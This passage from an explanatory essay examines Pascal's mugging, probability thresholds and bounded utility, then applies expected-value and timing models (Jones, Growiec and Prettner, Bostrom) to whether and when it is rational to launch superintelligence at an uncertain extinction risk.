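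He doesn't trust the intuition against fanaticism. In one study he cites, many people considered an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm no worse than one with no risk. People who treat a 1% risk as no risk are poor judges of whether a one-in-a-trillion chance matters. This weakens the intuition without giving a positive reason to accept fanaticism.

One of his arguments for fanaticism starts from the principle that if one gamble is better than another, it should still be better when every outcome in both is worth twice as much. He shows that anyone who rejects fanaticism must either give up this principle or accept sudden jumps, where no prize at one probability, however large, is better than a trivial prize at a slightly higher probability.

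His most unusual argument concerns the ancient Indus Valley. Suppose someone thinks that a 1 in 20,000 chance of saving a vast number of lives is no better than saving one life for certain. They also care about the total value of everything that ever happens, including events in the Indus Valley 4,000 years ago, which they know little about. If their uncertainty about those events has a wide enough spread (about 20,000 lives) and very long tails, the long shot becomes more likely than the safe option to reach some levels of total value, and at least as likely to reach every other level. They then have to call the long shot better. But they also know that if they learned the truth about the Indus Valley, whatever it was, they would no longer think so.

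The fanatic is in a similarly strange position. Given two St Petersburg gambles, a fanatic knows that they would trade the result of the first for the second gamble, whatever that result was, yet they can't call the second gamble better before the first is played. Both puzzles depend on distributions with no finite average. They show that unlimited value is hard to reason about consistently, and they don't clearly favour either side.

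### A limit on value

The most direct way to refuse the mugger is to put an upper limit on value, or at least on the utility used in decisions. If no amount of happy life could be worth more than a million times the contents of Pascal's wallet, then a one in 10 quadrillion chance of any amount is worth at most a ten-billionth of its contents.

The limit causes problems when outcomes come close to it. Beckstead and Thomas suppose that ten billion extra years of happy life would come very close. Imagine a coin toss that gives a person those years on heads and an hour of misery on tails. If someone offered to raise the prize to 10⁸⁰ years but add one second to the misery, a person with this limit should refuse. How much good an act does would also depend on how close the world already is to the limit. Lifting hundreds of millions of people out of poverty could count for almost nothing if many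 wonderful lives had been lived in distant galaxies long ago.

Yudkowsky's mugger threatens to kill people, so resisting him requires a limit on how bad things can get. With such a limit, deaths beyond some number would hardly matter, which is even harder to accept than a limit on how good things can get.

A person who is unsure which moral theory is right may also end up reckless. One popular approach is to weight each theory and add up the utilities. If any theory with some weight puts no upper limit on utility, the sum has no upper limit either, so even a small doubt about the limit makes the person reckless. Beckstead and Thomas suggest that this may be an objection to adding up theories this way.

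A limit needn't affect concern about human extinction, though. Someone could set it high enough for eight billion deaths to count almost in full, but low enough for astronomical numbers of future lives to add little. Nobody has a principled way to choose the limit.

### A threshold for probabilities

Another solution is to ignore any probability below some threshold. Kosonen calls this probability discounting in the interview *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities*. In the eighteenth century, the naturalist Buffon proposed a threshold of 1 in 10,000, roughly the chance that a man of 56 would die within a day, a risk that such men ignored in practice. Condorcet suggested about 1 in 145,000. The philosopher Bradley Monton, a modern defender of the idea, sets his threshold at about 1 in 2 quadrillion. Pascal could keep his wallet under any of these thresholds, but Buffon's is 200 billion times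 higher than Monton's.

In its simplest form, the rule depends on how finely someone divides the possibilities. A 5% risk of extinction could consist of a thousand detailed scenarios, each with a probability of 1 in 20,000. Under Buffon's threshold, a person who considered them one at a time would ignore them all. Beckstead and Thomas fix this problem by ranking outcomes from worst to best and ignoring only the extreme ends of the range, except to break ties. The thousand scenarios then count together because they are all about equally bad.

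The repaired rule still treats nearly equal probabilities very differently on either side of its threshold. A person using Buffon's threshold could accept 9,205 of the devil's trades but would have to refuse the next, even though it offers ten times as many years for the same small loss of probability as before. They would also prefer a single year at a probability just above the threshold to 10⁸⁰ years at a probability just below it. Yann LeCun's estimate for AI doom is under 0.01%, and that upper limit is the same as Buffon's threshold. Under the rule, about 800,000 expected deaths would count in full if the probability were 0.011% and not at all if it were 0.009%.

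People who ignore small probabilities can also lose money through a series of trades. Suppose someone has a ticket with a 1 in 200 chance of getting them into a second draw, which has a 1 in 100 chance of saving a million lives. The overall chance is 1 in 20,000, so they ignore it and pay a dollar to swap the ticket for one that saves a single life if they reach the second draw. If they reach it, the chance of saving a million lives is 1 in 100, which is too high to ignore, so they pay another dollar to swap back. They have spent two dollars to get the ticket they started with. They could avoid this by sticking to their original plan and keeping the ticket that saves one life, but they would then have to disregard a 1 in 100 chance of saving a million.

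### Doubting extravagant promises

A third approach, called a leverage penalty, accepts unlimited value but lowers the probability as the promise grows. Wikipedia's *Pascal's mugging* credits this idea to the economist Robin Hanson. If one person controls the fate of *N* others, only about one in *N* of the people involved can have that control, so the probability that a particular stranger has it should start at no more than about 1/*N*. Promising ten times as much makes the claim ten times less likely, so the mugger gains nothing by raising his offer.

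Yudkowsky has objected that if *N* is 3↑↑↑↑3, nothing a human being could ever observe would be strong enough evidence to overcome the penalty. A person would have to go on disbelieving the mugger even if the mugger tore open the sky, which in practice is as bad as setting the probability to zero.

The penalty does little harm for numbers like eight billion. The chance that a randomly chosen person runs a leading AI company is around one in a billion, but ordinary evidence is easily enough to establish who does. The penalty is therefore enough to reject a bare claim of great influence, but not one backed by good evidence.

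In *Planning for Pascal's Mugging*, Russell (2022) explores a more modest correction. A friend advises Pascal to allow for mistakes in his own estimates of expected utility. The larger the benefit he calculates, the more reason he has to suspect an error.

### One donor and a million donors

Suppose the risk of extinction from AI is 5%, and a donor can lower it by one in a hundred million. If she ignores probabilities below 1 in 10,000, she still counts the risk itself, which is 500 times higher than that threshold. But the chance that her gift prevents extinction is 10,000 times lower than the threshold, so she ignores it and doesn't donate.

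If a million people are in the same position and their effects add up, together they can lower the risk by

1,000,000 × 1/100,000,000 = 1%,

a full percentage point, from 5% to 4%. That would save 80 million lives in expectation, or 80 per donor. But if each of them applies the threshold to their own gift, nobody gives, and the risk stays at 5%. Deciding as a group, they would all give. The rule gives opposite answers about the same million gifts, depending on who counts as the one making the decision. It would even tell a group of 9,999 donors to keep their money and a group of 10,001 to give it.

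The conflict arises because the donor applied the threshold to the difference she makes, but she could apply it to the outcome instead. The probability of extinction is 5% without her gift and 4.999999% with it. Both are far above the threshold, so she can count the difference in full. Pascal can still ignore the mugger under this rule, because the magical reward is extremely improbable whatever he does. This seems the better way to use a threshold, for policies as well as for people. An airline, for example, shouldn't ignore a fault just because it is unlikely to cause a crash on any one flight.

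A large risk can be made up of many dangers that each seem too unlikely to count. A government that faced 10,000 independent threats, each with a 1 in 20,000 chance of killing everyone, could dismiss every one of them and still run a 39% risk of extinction.

Monton argues that people can ignore small probabilities because they live only once and can't repeat a long shot often enough to expect a success. Wilkinson replies that how the world goes depends on countless people's decisions, and across all of them even very long shots will sometimes succeed. This reply works for gambles that succeed or fail separately, but it doesn't quite fit extinction, because all the donors are betting on the same event and their successes and failures can't average out. Their gifts are worthwhile because together they change the odds of that event by more than a tiny amount.

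In *Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future*, Kosonen (2023) argues that people who ignore tiny probabilities can still give priority to the far future. The donors are one example of how this could be true, but only if their combined effect really is as large as a percentage point.

### Which estimates are Pascalian

A case for action is Pascalian if it depends on multiplying a minuscule probability by a vast payoff. If the probability of extinction from AI is 1–10%, the case for action doesn't depend on that. Those estimates are at least a hundred times higher than Buffon's threshold, the highest of the three, and the lives of people already born are enough to make a risk of that size important. Even the median superforecaster's 0.38% is 38 times the threshold. *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore* criticizes how people now use "Pascal's mugging" for any argument that combines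 a low probability with high stakes. Someone who thinks the 5% estimate has no basis may have a good objection to the evidence, but a well-founded 5% risk would be a reason to act under any of the views above.

A one-in-a-million chance of extinction is a harder case, which Buffon would ignore and Monton wouldn't. The risk amounts to 8,000 expected deaths among people now alive, which could justify a modest programme, much as the similar risk from large asteroids justifies looking for them. It couldn't justify halting a major industry unless the calculation also included enormous numbers of future people, which would make the argument much more like Pascal's mugging.

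The same doubt applies to the effect of one person's work, even when the risk itself is large. In Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, a stranger in a pub asks for a pint on the grounds that everyday actions have an infinitesimal chance of affecting humanity's fate. His argument relies on plausible facts about the long-term future instead of magic. But the Effective Altruism Forum's *Pascal's mugging* compares work on existential risk with voting, where one person's chance of changing the result is also tiny and few people call it a mugging. A vote is a known share of a decision that millions of people are making. The donor's gift resembles a vote if there is good reason to think that a million such gifts would lower the risk by a percentage point. If nobody can say what a million gifts would achieve, her estimate of one in a hundred million is as much a guess as Pascal's one in 10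 quadrillion.

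## When is it rational to risk all of humanity at odds nobody knows?

The systems that might kill everyone might also cure most diseases and make the world far richer, so building them is a bet with a prize as well as a danger. Let the status quo be worth 1, extinction 0 and success *k*. If the probability of extinction is *p*, taking the bet has an expected value of (1 − *p*)*k*, which is more than 1 when

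*p* < 1 − 1/*k*.

The bet is worth taking at any risk below 90% if success would be ten times as good as the status quo, but only at a risk below about 9% if success would be 1.1 times as good. Two people who agree that the risk is 20% can therefore make opposite choices because they disagree about how good success would be.

The status quo isn't safe either, but its value of 1 already accounts for wars, pandemics and ordinary deaths, as well as any progress people would make without superintelligence. If the world would become rich and healthy anyway, only more slowly, *k* is closer to 1.

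### What the prize is worth

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, estimates how much extinction risk faster economic growth could justify. In his main model, using AI carries a single, immediate risk of extinction. If people survive, consumption grows by 10% a year instead of 2%. The highest acceptable risk is one minus the ratio of expected well-being without AI to expected well-being with it. This is the formula above, with *k* worked out from economic assumptions.

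The most important assumption is how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer, which economists describe with a number, γ. When γ is 1, utility is logarithmic, so each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being and there is no upper limit. When γ is above 1, well-being has an upper limit.

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Unlimited consumption at once | Unlimited consumption and half the death rate |
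|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

The acceptable risk falls from 35% to 4.9% when γ rises from about 1 to 2. Jones values a year of life at six times what an average American consumes in a year. When γ is 2, this means Americans already have six-sevenths of the maximum possible yearly well-being, so even unlimited wealth could raise it by only a sixth. Ordinary growth would eventually provide much of that gain.

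Longer lives make far more difference. Jones assumes a death rate of 1% a year, which gives a life expectancy of 100 years, and discounts the future by a further 1% a year. Halving the death rate cuts the total discount from 2% to 1.5%, which makes a steady stream of well-being worth a third more. That makes *k* about 1.33 and the acceptable risk 25%, even if consumption doesn't rise.

Giving more weight to the future can raise or lower the acceptable extinction risk. Jones tried a much lower discount rate, with unlimited consumption and γ at 3. The acceptable risk fell to 0.9% if AI didn't lengthen lives, because extinction would destroy a more valuable future. If AI halved the death rate, the acceptable risk rose to 91%, because the longer lives also counted for more.

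Jones also considers a society that can stop using the AI at any time. Growth is 10% a year, and he assumes, for illustration, that each year of use brings a 1% risk of extinction. With logarithmic utility, people should run the AI for 40 years, which multiplies consumption by 55 and carries a one-in-three chance of extinction. If γ is 2, they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have taken a 4% risk. If the yearly risk is 2%, they shouldn't start in any of the cases he tried.

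These results assume that a 10% chance of everyone dying is no worse than the certain death of 10% of people. Jones points out that many people would consider the chance of extinction worse, and that this would lower the acceptable risks.

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, use a similar method and get a much stricter limit. They assume that very fast growth requires people to hand over the main economic and political decisions to AI, because slow human decisions would otherwise hold it back. In their baseline, growth is 30% a year, the discount rate is 3% and the curvature of utility is 1.5. An immediate extinction risk is then tolerable only below 0.28%. (One passage in the paper gives 0.0028%, which doesn't match the table of results.) The limit is about 45% with logarithmic utility and about 0.001% with a curvature of 2.

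In the baseline, the planner would build the AI even if extinction were certain, as long as it came at least 196 years after AI takes control. With logarithmic utility, the minimum is 42 years. A planner who didn't discount the future at all would refuse in both cases, because humanity could go on forever if it didn't build the AI.

The 0.28% depends heavily on how good life already is. Their tables imply that today's consumption is about 47,000 times the level at which life would be worth nothing. That puts people within half a percent of the highest possible quality of life, so growth can add almost nothing. If today's consumption were only 47 times that level, the same equations would allow a risk of about 9%. The 0.28% is therefore a weak basis for a safety standard, but it shows that someone who considers life in a rich country nearly as good as it can get should accept very little risk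 for more money.

### When *p* itself is uncertain

Suppose someone thinks the risk is either 0.1% or 20% and finds the two equally likely. For a single bet, their probability of extinction is the average,

0.5 × 0.1% + 0.5 × 20% = 10.05%.

They should use the arithmetic mean of 0.1% and 20%, which is 10.05%, rather than the geometric mean, √(0.001 × 0.2), or about 1.4%. If *k* is 1.1, the expected value at 10.05% is 0.989, so they should refuse. At 1.4% it would be 1.085, and they would wrongly accept. Whether a geometric mean is a good way to combine different experts' estimates is a separate question.

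Only the average risk matters for a single bet, but the spread of possible risks also matters when the same unknown risk is taken repeatedly. Suppose humanity launches ten similar AI systems, each with the same risk of causing extinction, and that risk is equally likely to be 0.1% or 20%. The chance of surviving all ten launches is 99% at the lower risk and about 11% at the higher one, for an overall chance of 55%. Using the average risk of 10.05% for every launch would give only 35% (0.8995^10).

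The difference arises because each safe launch is evidence that the risk is low, and using 10.05% every time ignores that evidence. After one safe launch, the probability that the risk is low rises from 50% to 56%, and the chance of extinction at the next launch is 8.9%. After nine safe launches, the probability that the risk is low is 88%, and the chance of extinction at the tenth is 2.5%.

This reassurance applies only if every launch carries the same risk. If Evan Hubinger is right to fear later models much more than current ones, ten safe launches of weaker systems would be little evidence that the eleventh will be safe.

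The size of the prize may also depend on the risk. Jones thinks AI is most likely to be dangerous in the cases where it could raise living standards most. Suppose a weak system has *k* = 1.05 and a risk of 0.1%, while a powerful one has *k* = 1.3 and a risk of 20%. If the two are equally likely, the bet is worth 1.044. Multiplying the average prize by the average chance of survival gives 1.057, which is too high because the larger prize comes with the larger risk.

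### What a test is worth

Someone who doesn't know whether the risk is 0.1% or 20% has a third option, which is to find out first. Let *k* be 1.1 again, and suppose a free and perfect test reveals the true risk. If it is 0.1%, they launch and expect 1.0989. If it is 20%, they refuse and keep 1. The expected value before the test is

0.5 × 1.0989 + 0.5 × 1 ≈ 1.049.

Without the test, their best choice was to refuse, so the test is worth 0.049, or almost 5% of the value of the status quo. An imperfect test that detects 80% of dangerous systems and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones would be worth about two-thirds as much.

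The test has value only if the result could change the decision. If *k* were 10, the bet would be worth taking even at a 20% risk, so anyone who had to choose between launching now and never launching would gain nothing from the test. The test also has no value if a company will launch whatever the result.

### The cost of waiting

Testing takes time, and people die in the meantime. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) considers only the interests of people already alive, about 170,000 of whom die every day. He compares developing superintelligence to a risky operation for an otherwise fatal disease rather than to Russian roulette, because everyone alive today will die without a medical breakthrough.

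In his simplest model, people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence. If superintelligence succeeds, medicine keeps everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, and life expectancy rises to about 1,400 years. *k* is then 35, so launching at once increases life expectancy at any risk below 97%. If superintelligence adds only 20 years, *k* is 1.5 and the limit is 33%.

Those limits count every year of life equally. Bostrom notes that few people would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining years or killed them at once, even with a small bonus for playing. If a second forty years is worth less to someone than the first, *k* is lower than the ratio of lifespans. The longer life is also speculative, since nobody has shown that superintelligence could stop ageing.

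Bostrom then adds the option of waiting while safety research reduces the risk. The table gives the delay that maximises expected years of life, without discounting. A 10% annual fall takes a 20% risk to 18% after one year.

| Yearly fall in the risk | Risk starts at 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | no delay | no delay | no delay | 14.3 years |
| 10% | no delay | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
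| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Waiting is worthwhile as long as it saves more people from a failed launch than die of ordinary causes during the delay. The best delay can be short when research is very fast, because the risk is soon low, and also when research is very slow, because waiting achieves little. Discounting future years by 3% lengthens some delays. With a starting risk of 20% that falls by 10% a year, the best delay rises from 8 months to 2.6 years.

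The model seems to exaggerate the cost of a short delay. To get an average of 40 remaining years, Bostrom uses a constant death rate of one in 40, or 2.5% a year. But 170,000 deaths a day is about 62 million a year, or less than 0.8% of the world's population. Most people alive now are fairly young and will die decades from now. If today's actual death rate replaces his 2.5%, the best delay in the same undiscounted example is about eleven years, and people should launch when the risk is around 6% instead of 19%. (The delay would be somewhat shorter after allowing for the rise in the death rate as people now alive grow older.)

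Bostrom expects the most useful research to become possible once developers have the finished system and can study it directly. He therefore favours reaching that point quickly and then pausing before full deployment, often for months or a few years. This plan requires someone who can hold back a finished system even when competitors may be about to finish their own.

In another version, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* adds safety tests that a system fails with a probability equal to its risk. The tests raise expected well-being by between 0.06% and 3.6%, depending on the scenario. They sometimes lead to an earlier launch, and in one scenario the average delay falls from 6.3 years to 4.2, because systems that keep passing can be launched earlier than those that fail. The best plan is then to decide when to launch based on the test results rather than choose a date in advance.

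Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma’*, extended Jones's model to cover pauses, and later reported an error in the code that set their length. With the corrected code, pausing is the best choice in some cases.

A pause can also make things worse. Bostrom's examples include work moving to less careful countries or to the military, and a build-up of computing power that leads to a sudden jump in AI abilities when the pause ends. If people pause too early and nothing happens, they may refuse to pause again when it would help. These are good reasons to design a pause carefully, but they don't show that launching sooner is better. A comparison would have to include the ways a rushed launch could go wrong, such as developers ignoring a failed test.

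Other critics object to what the paper leaves out. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* expected people to quote its calculations in support of acceleration, even though the calculations assume away most of the moral and practical problems. The reply was that counting only existing people isn't the right view overall, but may be part of it. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom calls the case for acceleration "abhorrent" in present circumstances. He is 58, so under the model he has more reason to hurry than most people, but he fears that AI will kill him before he is 65.

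Someone who gives future lives full weight would probably accept a year's delay to cut the risk of extinction by even a hundredth of a percentage point, since a year is a tiny part of a future that might last millions of years.

### Betting everything again and again

In 2022, the economist Tyler Cowen asked Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, about a game with a 51% chance of creating a second Earth and a 49% chance of destroying the one we have. Bankman-Fried was willing to play, and to keep playing double or nothing, if the new Earths were separate from the first and as valuable.

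Each round passes the test in the acceptance formula, because the risk is 49% and the limit when *k* is 2 is 50%. The expected number of Earths is 0.51 × 2 = 1.02 after one round and 1.02^10, or about 1.22, after ten. But the chance that anything is left after ten rounds is 0.51^10, or about 0.12%. Nearly all of the expected value comes from the roughly one case in 840 in which there are 1,024 Earths. With more rounds, the expected value grows without limit, and extinction becomes almost certain.

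Gamblers call a loss that ends all further betting ruin. The Kelly rule, which the physicist John Kelly published in 1956, avoids it by maximising the expected logarithm of wealth instead of expected wealth. If someone bets a fraction *f* of their money at even odds, with a 51% chance of winning, they should choose *f* to maximise

0.51 × log(1 + *f*) + 0.49 × log(1 − *f*).

The best fraction is 0.51 − 0.49, or 2%. At *f* = 1 the last term is minus infinity, so a gambler following the rule never stakes everything when total loss is possible, however good the odds. Over a long enough series of bets, this gambler will almost certainly grow rich, whereas staking everything each time almost certainly leads to ruin.

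The Kelly rule is hard to apply to superintelligence. A gambler can bet 2% of their money, but an AI that might kill everyone puts all of humanity at risk. The launch may also happen only once, and the main argument for the rule depends on many repetitions. Taken literally, the rule gives any chance of extinction a value of minus infinity, so it would forbid a one-in-a-trillion chance in exchange for any benefit if refusing carried no such risk. But humanity could also go extinct without AI, so both options have a value of minus infinity and the rule doesn't favor either.

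Jones's logarithmic utility gives the opposite result, that it can be rational to accept a one-in-three risk of extinction. This is because he applies the logarithm only to what living people consume and gives death a value of zero, not minus infinity. The decision therefore depends as much on how a person values extinction as on the curve they use for wealth.

Repeated bets still describe one way AI might develop. Suppose companies release ten generations of AI, each with an independent 5% risk of extinction and a *k* of 1.1. Each release looks worthwhile because its expected value is 1.045, and the whole series has an expected value of about 1.55. But humanity has a 40% chance of not surviving the series. If well-being has a ceiling, later generations will bring smaller improvements, which will eventually be too small to justify a 5% risk. Regulators should therefore consider when the series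 should stop, as well as whether the next release is acceptable.

### Choosing with only a range

The calculations so far gave 0.1% and 20% equal weight. Someone might reply that they have no basis for any weights and can only say that the risk is somewhere between those two numbers. Such a range is called an imprecise probability, and it is used when there isn't enough evidence to settle on one number. The expected value of the bet is then also a range.

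| Value of success (*k*) | Expected value if *p* = 20% | Halfway between | Expected value if *p* = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.88 | 0.989 | 1.099 |
| 1.2 | 0.96 | 1.079 | 1.199 |
| 1.3 | 1.04 | 1.169 | 1.299 |

A cautious person can judge each option by its worst expected value. They would then refuse the gamble when *k* is 1.1 or 1.2 and accept it when *k* is 1.3. They don't need to invent weights, but their decision depends entirely on the highest probability of extinction they consider. Adding one expert estimate of 99.9% would make them refuse unless success were more than a thousand times as good as the status quo.

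Judging by the worst case doesn't always favour caution, either. Suppose other dangers have up to a 30% chance of ending humanity if nobody builds superintelligence, and a successful launch would remove them. If the value of 1 assumes that those dangers never happen, the worst expected value of refusing is 0.7. The worst expected value of launching is 0.88 when *k* is 1.1, so a person who chooses the option with the better worst case would launch.

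Another approach is to give part of the weight to the worst end of the range and the rest to the best end. When *k* is 1.2, someone should accept unless the worst end gets more than about 83% of the weight. When *k* is 1.1, that threshold falls to 45%. This method uses both ends of the range but doesn't account for any evidence that the truth lies near one of them. The weight also expresses the person's attitude to uncertainty, so no fact about AI can show that it is wrong. For a single bet, weighting the ends equally gives the same answer as a precise probability of 10.05%, which the person had said they couldn't justify.

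A third method is to minimise regret, the difference between what a person gets and what they could have had if they had known the risk. If *k* is 1.2, launching at a 20% risk leaves them 0.04 worse off than refusing, while refusing at a 0.1% risk leaves them 0.199 worse off than launching. Someone minimising their largest possible regret should therefore launch, although judging by the worst case would make them refuse. If *k* is 1.1, the largest regrets are 0.12 for launching and 0.099 for refusing, so they should refuse. One flaw is that adding a third option, even one they wouldn't choose, can change which of the first two has the smaller regret.

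All three methods lead to the same decision at *k* = 1.3, and the first and last also agree at *k* = 1.1, so it isn't always necessary to settle which method is best. Where they disagree, it makes more sense to look for a way to test the system, or to launch it in a form that people can reverse, than to let the choice of method determine whether to risk human extinction.

### Who agreed to the bet

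Bostrom's patient can ask about the operation and refuse it, but a launch of superintelligence would impose the risk on everyone at once, including people who had said no and children too young to be asked.

People also have very different reasons to accept the risk. Jones expects poor people to be more willing to gamble on higher living standards, because extra consumption is worth more to them. Bostrom adds the old and the sick, who may not live long enough to benefit from a later, safer launch. He thinks society should launch sooner if it gives extra weight to the worst-off, as many ethical theories recommend.

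That argument assumes the worst-off would share in the gains. For someone who gets no benefit from success, *k* is 1 and the acceptable risk is zero. A company's owners who expect their lives to become twice as good can accept a risk of up to 50%, while a person who expects a 5% improvement can accept less than 5%. How a government plans to distribute the gains therefore affects how much risk its citizens have reason to accept.

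The people who decide may be unusually willing to gamble. Growiec and Prettner think the decision will probably be made by a few political leaders or heads of AI companies, and that these leaders' careers suggest exceptionally little fear of existential risk. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* suggests that a risk of a few percent could be rational for humanity to take, but that selfish decision-makers would rationally accept a higher one. Sharing safety techniques with them might increase the danger, because a developer who would have waited could decide that launching was now safe enough.

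Competition can lead to a launch that nobody wants. Suppose *k* is 1.1, and two companies each believe that their own system has a 15% risk and the other's has 20%. If a company expects its rival to launch first, holding back is worth 1.1 × 0.8 = 0.88, and launching first is worth 1.1 × 0.85 = 0.935. Each therefore has a reason to launch, although both would prefer that neither did, which is worth 1. An agreement not to launch would be better for everyone if each company could check that the other was keeping it.

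Requiring everyone's consent would be too strict, because any one person could block a launch that would save millions of lives. People dying of diseases that AI might cure haven't consented to waiting either. Societies allow air travel and power stations without asking every person who lives nearby, but these operate under public rules, someone can be held responsible for an accident, and most people survive to change the rules. After extinction, nobody would be left to hold anyone responsible or change the rules, so the public needs a say before the launch. A chief executive who thinks the bet is a good one has the right to risk only their own life and money on it.
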